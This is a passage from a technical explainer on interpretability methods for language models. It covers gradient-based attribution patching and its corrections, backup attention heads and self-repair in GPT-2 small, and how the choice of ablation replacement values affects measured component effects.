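The gradient and the single ablation agree here, but neither measures the joint effect of the two scores. Edin and colleagues' correction, GIM, recomputes softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads the weight onto positions with different values, so the differences no longer vanish. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the causal question determines whether to estimate the joint or the individual effect.

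### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later components. Its total effect is the change in output when the later components respond, and its direct effect is the change when they keep their original values. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large for the indirect one, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total, and a slightly larger error would make it zero.

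AtP\* handles this with a step called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimates each time, and averages their absolute sizes. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect path runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the total of 1.10 by 11 to get 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is luck, but the component no longer looks irrelevant.

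In Pythia 12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect paths. Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helps less with averages over many prompts than with single prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

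### Averaging the gradient along the way

Researchers also score edges, the connections between components, to find circuits. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the attribution patching formula to each edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP scores with the effects of real patches on a code-documentation task and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than a slower search that used real patches. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because the ranking of the edges matters more than their exact scores.

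KL divergence is a common output measure of how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. Before any patch the two are identical, so the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value, and every gradient is zero. With this measure, EAP would score every edge in the network as irrelevant.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. This method blends the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) of the original and corrupted prompts in several proportions, five in their experiments, and averages the gradient over the blends. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the correlation between its scores and those from real patching was above 0.8, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its top edges matched those from real patching better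 only up to about the first 50. This may be partly because blending the whole prompt changes all the components together, as in the min(1, a + b) example, while a real patch changes one.

The improvement still mattered in practice. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to an edge the model needs for this task, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP (a layer of neurons that follows attention).

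### The newer corrections

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with coefficients from an older method for tracing a prediction back through a network. In effect, the backward pass treats some nonlinear parts, such as the scaling factor in a normalization layer, as constants. They tested RelP on sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a drink to," which the model should continue with "Ann."

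*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the straight-line estimate, where δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a(1 − a) at a = 1, the straight-line estimate for removing a is +1 and the curvature term is −1, which sum to the correct answer, 0. For the saturated unit, the slope and the curvature are both 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. A version with several steps is more accurate. With five steps from a = 2 down to 0, it gives −0.8, where the true change is −1.

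RelP reports agreement with real patching as correlations, so higher figures are better. Zhang and Wang report it as errors on the five components with the largest real effects, measured as a share of the range of effects, so lower figures are better.

| Correction | Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, MLP outputs | GPT-2 Large, names | 0.006 | 0.956 |
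| RelP, MLP outputs | Qwen2-7B, names | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Curvature, five steps | Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Curvature, five steps | Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |

Both methods can be very accurate, but not reliably. The error on factual recall hardly changed, and in Pythia 410M a single curvature step raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang also describe an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. The curvature term moved it up to 12th.

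Another problem with the curvature correction is that it needs extra backward passes for each component, while a real patch needs one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Once a component looks suspicious, patching it seems simpler.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small representative sample of components, take the median error of the gradient estimates, and add it to the estimates for all the components they haven't patched. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, the total error on three tasks was between 0.7% and 1.2% of the total effect. This was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

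These are the most impressive figures of the group, but they describe the components as a whole. Every unpatched component gets the same correction, so the correction would not reveal one with a large effect and an estimate near zero. The sample also has to be representative. Using the median error of the components with the largest estimates made the result worse in eight of nine settings. A related method that applies corrections from one set of prompts to another raised the error of average effects by 52% on one model's name task.

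GIM did best on a different test, the *MIB* (2025) benchmark, which scores how well circuits of different sizes preserve a model's behavior. On one of its two measures, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, though on the other it was about level with EAP-IG. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM with real patches of single components, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The results are compatible because GIM aims to measure joint effects, while patching a single component measures its effect alone, so the best available method for one definition of relevance can be a poor choice for another.

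The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two methods was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the real effect was negative.

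### Earlier doubts about gradient explanations

Many of these problems first came up with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some popular methods failed this test, including guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as they pass back through the network.

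Two papers from 2021 complicated that verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every method that left the gradients unaltered responded to random weights, but suggested that this was possibly only because random weights make the gradients noisier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that the outcome depends on the data, since guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing shows only that a score depends on the weights, not that it predicts the effect of an ablation.

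Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim raised a more basic objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They proved that for rich enough classes of models, methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input. (Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.) For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of a = 1, the functions a(1 − a), −a(1 − a) and the constant 0 all get a score of 0. The slopes at a = 1 are −1, +1 and 0, so we can't tell from the score whether a small increase in a would lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged. The researchers advise choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. For a question about removal, that means running the ablation. Research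 on splitting weights into components has also moved from gradients to learned ablations, as the section on predicting "her" explains.

### What a gradient can support

A zero gradient supports a claim of local insensitivity, but it doesn't show how far that insensitivity extends. The saturated unit can fall from 2 to 1 without changing the output. The function a(1 − a) also has a zero gradient at a = 0.5, but any change from that point lowers the output.

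Gradients also give a useful first ranking of components with little compute. Kramár and colleagues recommend then actually patching the components in descending order of estimated effect, which exposes overestimates. This works well for finding components that matter but less well for showing that one doesn't, because a component with a false zero goes to the bottom of the list, where nobody checks it. Dormant backups, the subject of the next section, can end up there too.

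Kramár and colleagues check the low-ranked components by patching random subsets of them. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the effect they could have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, but it can detect some redundancy even when they don't. If each subset includes A and B of the both-on network independently with probability 0.1, the output falls in 10% of the subsets that contain A and in none of the others. A's estimated effect is then 0.1, although patching A alone does nothing.

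## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a messier version of the two-neuron backup network in a real language model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers studied how it continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to." The right answer is "Mary," the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

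### How the model finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the later name-mover heads attend less to "John." The name-movers attend to the remaining name instead and raise its logit.

The three name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two negative name-movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to a name and lower its logit.

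Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name-movers together, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the answer. They named eight of these heads backup name-movers, though the selection was somewhat arbitrary because it depended on a 2% cutoff for effect size. Four of the eight resemble the name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favors the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

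In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the redundancy more closely. They used a single sentence template and set the heads' outputs to zero, which may be why their figures differ slightly from the original ones. The normal margin on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops when ablated one at a time | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
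| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate ablations. The but-for test gives a strange result here, because ablating the backups alone does slightly more damage than ablating the name-movers alone. With all eleven ablated, about half of the margin remains, so these heads can't account for all of it.

### Direct and total effects

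We can see the compensation by comparing the total and direct effects from the last section. Let M stand for all the other components between c and the output, and M(x) for their values in the normal run. Then

total effect = f(x; c := v) − f(x)

direct effect = f(x; c := v, M := M(x)) − f(x).

Measuring both takes three runs: a normal one that records every activation, one with c set to v, and one with c set to v and the other components held at their recorded values.

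Transformers allow a shortcut for the third run. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so if we keep the final normalization fixed, its contribution to any logit is the product of its output and the weights for that logit. If v is zero, the direct effect is the loss of that contribution.

In the backup network, ablating A has a total effect of 0 because B turns on. The direct effect is −1 because the third run holds B off. Measuring the direct effect this way is Halpern's test with all the other components frozen. In the both-on network, the third run holds B at 1, so the direct and total effects of ablating A are both 0. Comparing the two effects therefore reveals preemption but not overdetermination.

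Gong and colleagues found that the three name-movers in GPT-2 small together contribute 2.52 to the margin. Ablating them lowered the margin by only 0.28, so changes elsewhere must have made up about 2.24.

The eight backups supplied only half of that. Their combined contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the model's other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the second gain probably came from the negative name-movers. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads pushed less hard against the right name after the ablation, and that head 10.7 even began to push toward it.

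### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

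In "The Hydra Effect," McGrath et al. used prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of," and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since losing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated an earlier layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

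After the ablation, late MLP layers also lowered the logit of the model's top token less than they normally did. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, all these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Different kinds of compensation can produce the same gap between direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues illustrate with two toy networks. In both, a component adds 1 to a logit. In the first network, a backup component adds 0 normally and 1 when the original is missing. In the second, another component cancels the original, adding −1 normally and 0 when the original is missing. Ablating the original has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0 in both networks. But with or without the ablation, the logit is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. To tell backup from cancellation, we have to look at the second component itself.

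Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

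Part of this repair came from the model dividing the final residual stream by a measure of its size before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Describing this change in scaling as a backup mechanism taking over would be misleading.

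Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name-movers move names on other kinds of text. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, that the earliest one does it and signals that it is done, and that later heads act only if the job still needs doing. In support of this, they found that the backups began to move names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. However, they report anecdotally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the ablated signal before the ablation. The next section examines this account.

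### Searching for backups

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, finds backups without trying every combination of ablations. It starts from a set S of components already known to be important and searches for components that matter more once S is ablated.

Let z be the model's logits in the normal run, and let a subscript show what has been ablated. For each candidate u, they calculate

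- the effect of ablating u in the intact model: d_u = z − z_{u}
- the effect of ablating u when S is already gone: d_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S and u}
- the score: E(d_{u|S}) − E(d_u).

E measures the size of a change in the logits. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i and p_i is that token's probability in the normal run, then

E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it at zero, as it should. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer either.

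Some components are important whether or not S is present, and the subtraction gives u a score of 0 if its effect is the same in both conditions. Gong and colleagues prove that d_{u|S} − d_u is the sum of all the interactions between u and the members of S. When S contains a single component s, this is the effect of ablating u and s together, minus their separate effects. When S contains three components, the sum also includes interactions among three or four components at a time, and the method captures them without testing each combination. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the normal one.

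In both of the earlier two-neuron networks, B would get a positive score with S = {A}, because ablating B has no effect while A is intact but turns the output off once A is ablated. A positive score therefore shows that a component matters more after the ablation, but not that it was inactive before.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component if we only have certain measurements from the intact model. Take a network with the output

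Y = q + (1 − q) · b,

where q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it has been ablated. The backup b has an activation of 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but has no connection to the output.

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in Y when ablated alone | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in Y when ablated after the primary | 1 | 0 |

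The gradient for b is 1 − q, which is 0 while the primary is present. Any score that depends only on the first three rows must be the same for b and n. When q and b are each 0 or 1, the formula for Y is q OR b. So this is the both-on network with an unconnected neuron added, and b is active throughout even though it makes no difference.

The proof rules out the most common shortcut, which is to call a component irrelevant because its gradient and its single-ablation effect are both zero. It doesn't rule out every method that starts from the intact model. Someone who could read the wiring would see that n has no connection to Y. Integrated gradients would also work if it moved q and b together from 0 to 1, because that path passes through states in which the primary is partly missing. The attribution would be 0.5 for b and 0 for n.

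### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested their method on the eight known backups, with the three name-movers as S. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Ranking the heads at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Score | Measured in | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
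| AtP\* with GradDrop | intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating u | model without S | 0.758 |
| Change in the AtP\* score | both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |

AtP\*, the improved gradient method from the previous section, was the best of the standard attribution scores on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues calculated it with and without the name-movers and took the difference, it did almost as well as conditional co-ablation. So most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, and the choice of importance measure matters much less.

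Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name-movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation, so the intact model contained more information than the standard scores suggest. This doesn't contradict the proof, because that ranking uses relationships between heads and because real backups aren't perfectly dormant.

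To test whether any serious damage would bring out the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40 on new prompts, worse than guessing, so the method was finding backups for the name-movers in particular.

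The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, using only the intact model. They chose heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little to the margin. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

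Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response matters by ablating the name-movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, much as Halpern's definition holds B off while we remove A. The margin fell by about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The additional drop of 0.57 is only half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components responded in turn.

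The results on other models are less convincing. No one has a list of known backups for them, so Gong and colleagues used a different task, in which a model continues a random sequence that it has already seen once. They ablated the four heads that seemed most important for this task, then ten more chosen by each method, and measured the damage. On all eight models, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ten random heads. But on four of the eight, single ablation or AtP\* chose heads that did even more damage, because ablating any important head does damage in this test, whether or not the head was dormant. The test therefore provides little evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in these models.

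### Where the repair comes from in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, went back to the original task and divided the repair into parts. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and used the equation

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is how far the margin falls. R is the margin recovered because heads like the negative name-movers suppress the answer less once its signal is weaker. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

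Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers. Llama 3.1 8B and the Pythia and OPT model families showed a similar gap between damage and harm.

In Pythia, the repair was smaller in larger models. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough in each model to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected heads at their normal outputs, so those heads couldn't respond.

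| Pythia model | Direct loss (D) | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative number means that the margin rose. The two smallest models more than made up for the damage, mostly through weaker suppression at 410M and almost entirely through other attention heads at 1B. The 12B model made up for only about a third of the damage, but its backups still helped, since holding them fixed made the damage about 0.3 logits worse.

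This is partly because larger models have less suppression to release. In the normal run, the suppressing heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and by 0.2 in the 12B model. It is unclear why the other heads restored less. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response may be spread over more heads, some of which cancel each other out.

The same trend appeared when they rounded the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% to 91% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, and from 41% to 98% in OPT. An ablation that has no effect in a small model is therefore poor evidence that the same kind of damage would be harmless in a larger one. These results all come from one simple task, though, so they don't establish that self-repair disappears in today's much larger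 models.

### Was the backup used?

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the layer that normally produces an output is responsible for it, or the parts that take over after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda similarly asked whether a head is irrelevant or important if the model fully compensates for its removal. Gong and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 small support different answers depending on what we measure.

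| Measurement | 3 name-movers | 8 backups |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the margin in the normal run | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Drop when ablated alone | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Drop when ablated after the other group | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The first row is the one to use for explaining what produced "Mary" on these prompts, and it shows that the backups hardly matter. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler circuit, which included the name-movers but not the backups or the negative name-movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. "Unused" is a fair description of a head like 10.6, which contributes 0.07 normally and 0.21 when the name-movers are removed. It's a slight exaggeration for the eight backups together, since they contribute 0.57 and ablating them hurts performance somewhat.

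The last row matters more to someone who wants to remove the behavior, or to predict whether it will survive pruning or compression of the model, because deleting the name-movers would leave 89% of the margin in place. Wang and colleagues account for this in their standard for a complete circuit, which should match the full model even after the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit fails because it lacks the full model's backup heads. Their test for whether a head belongs in a circuit is similar to the "any combination of ablations" definition. A head belongs if removing some set of other heads makes it important. All eight backups passed, though some only narrowly.

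Robustness to ablation may be useful even though nobody ablates heads while a model is in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would use parameters for this, but developers do compress models, and a different input can also change which heads are active. Rushing and Nanda saw this when the backup heads moved names in other text.

The backups protect the behavior against the loss of the name-movers, but they don't make it secure in general. When Gong and colleagues ablated the S-inhibition heads instead, the margin fell by 1.31, more than four times as much as when they ablated the name-movers.

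## True-or-false neurons in four language models, and what to put in a removed part's place

The researchers who found backup components replaced a removed part's values with an average, values from other prompts, or zero, and each choice suits a different question.

| Ablation | Replacement for a_c(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What would the model output if c contributed nothing? |
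| Mean | c's average over a dataset | What if c had the same typical value on every input? |
| Resample | c's value on a random input | What if c's value had nothing to do with this input? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on average | How well could the model do without c's information about the input? |
| Counterfactual | c's value on a matched input | Does the difference between these two inputs reach the output through c? |

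### Information a network ignores, and information it can do without

These ablations can disagree even in the both-on network, where A and B both copy x and Y = A OR B. Suppose x is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half. If we zero B, Y equals A and is always right, so B looks irrelevant. If we resample B, it becomes 0 or 1 at random. When x is 0, B is 1 half the time and wrongly turns Y on. Y is then wrong on 25% of runs, so B looks relevant.

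Both results are correct. The network can work without B because A carries the same information, but a wrong value of B can still change the output. All the errors occur on x = 0, so neither ablation shows that B matters on x = 1.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a network doesn't use an activation, they usually mean that the activation carries no information that matters for the task, even if the network needs it to stay in its usual range. They can't mean it literally, because replacing the activation with a huge number would wreck almost any real network. A resampled value is normal for the component but unrelated to the current input. Zero and mean ablation can put the network into states it never normally enters, and they remove variation that it may rely on.

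Causal scrubbing applies resampling to a whole explanation. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D comes on if either check succeeds. The third number and another component, C, supposedly don't matter. The algorithm works backward from the output, swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this is harmless. A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can come from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3, and C's can come from any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps in the same run, then repeats the process with new random inputs. The explanation passes if average performance hardly changes.

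The algorithm replaces everything supposedly irrelevant at once, so it can detect components that compensate for each other. If we declared both A and B irrelevant in the both-on network, scrubbing would make Y random. But a pass only reflects the average result, so C could still matter on some inputs.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, are more critical of resampling. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, or it can "spoof" the rest of the model with false information, as B did when its replacement was 1 on an input of 0. They want to measure only the deletion, so they train a constant to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over a dataset. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because resampling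 averages the damage from values that are each no better than that constant. In the both-on network, the best constant for B is 0, which does no damage.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage in the usual experiments comes from giving the model misleading values rather than from removing information.

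Optimal ablation doesn't work for a claim about one input, however. If the dataset contains only x, the best constant is a_c(x) itself, so the output stays the same and every component counts as irrelevant.

### Neurons that carry the verdict

Ahmad and colleagues studied replacement values using a signal whose meaning is fairly clear. They asked four models from 2024 whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one attribute, such as the name of a city. They kept the pairs the model judged correctly and measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

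In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the model's verdict. They replaced these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement, then measured the margin again, adding the margins for the true and false statements.

| Model | Core neurons | Normal margin | Margin after the swap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
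| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This is a big effect for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand, but they don't necessarily produce half of the verdict, because the swap replaces evidence for the right answer with evidence for the wrong one instead of only removing it. If the margin falls roughly in a straight line as the signal changes, removing the signal without reversing it would lower the margin by only about a quarter.

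After the full swap, the average margin still favored the right answer. If we judged by the top answer alone, the core neurons would look irrelevant on a typical statement.

### What dose is zero?

Ahmad and colleagues put all the replacement values for a core neuron on one scale. Let a be its activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. An equivalent form of their formula for the dose of a replacement v is

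λ = (v − m) / (a − m).

At λ = +1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has its partner's value, so the signal is fully reversed. At λ = 0, its value is halfway between the two and favors neither answer.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2.5. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2.5)/1.5 = −1.67. Here are the other doses, if the neuron's average over the dataset is 2:

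| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| Mean (2) | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |

Zeroing the neuron on the true statement makes it signal "false" more strongly than it normally does on the false statement. On the false statement, zeroing strengthens the correct signal. The neuron carries the same kind of information on both statements, but after zeroing, the model might get the true one wrong and the false one right, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron matters only for true statements. Replacing the activation with its mean is closer to neutral, but it slightly reverses the signal on one statement and leaves a third of it on the other.

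Doses also vary widely in practice. If a neuron has nearly the same activation on both statements, a − m is small, and even a modest replacement can be a very large dose. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation reached a dose of magnitude 5.1. They also measured mean ablation of two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small on the same scale. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements gives doses that cluster around +1 and −1, so about half the draws change little, and one null result is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

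### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues then asked how other components respond to the core. They picked 97 neurons and other directions in the weights that promote or suppress words about truth, such as "true," "wrong" or "lie." Of these, 81 come after the core and can respond to it.

They set the core to a dose λ and measured how far the margin fell when they gave one of these components its value from the partner statement. They call this fall the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, they fitted a straight line:

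E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is a component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

For one neuron in Mistral's last layer, own and γ are both about −0.40 on true statements, so the line gives a contribution of −0.80 in the normal run, −0.40 when the core is neutral and 0 when the core is reversed. The neuron normally pushes against the right answer, and it pushes less as the core's signal weakens. It doesn't support the right answer at any point in this range, but someone who measured only the change after an ablation would see its contribution rise by 0.40 or 0.80 and might describe this as compensation.

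Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportions may reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the components more than they reflect the models. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. Ahmad and colleagues note that missing the cutoff doesn't show that a component is unconnected to the core.

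The straight line is only an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the half-dose contributions better. The cutoff for the 68 tested only whether the slope was zero, not whether the response was straight. The response levels off beyond full reversal, so the line would not be reliable for the zero ablation in the example above.

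The weights also provide some evidence that the connection is already part of the network and not created by the ablation. The more closely a component's input weights align with the direction that the core writes to, the larger the magnitude of γ tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Normalization, to which Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's result, which came from deleting heads rather than swapping values.

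### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They used two name-movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and made pairs by swapping the two names. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers. Seven of them fit the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the negative name-movers, had the steepest slope, with γ = −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

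Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, which became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues swapped head 10.7 along with the core.

They conclude that when a backup appears to switch on, a connection that was already active is being released. The seven heads responded gradually as the name-movers' signal weakened, including at doses where the name-movers still favored the right name. If a head activated only after the name-movers failed, its contribution would stay flat until then and jump.

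This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads, but weaker evidence against dormant backups. In the formula Y = q + (1 − q) · b from the last section, an active backup b contributes 1 − q. If q could fall gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution would rise in a straight line from 0 to 1. So a backup that does nothing in the normal run can also have a negative γ.

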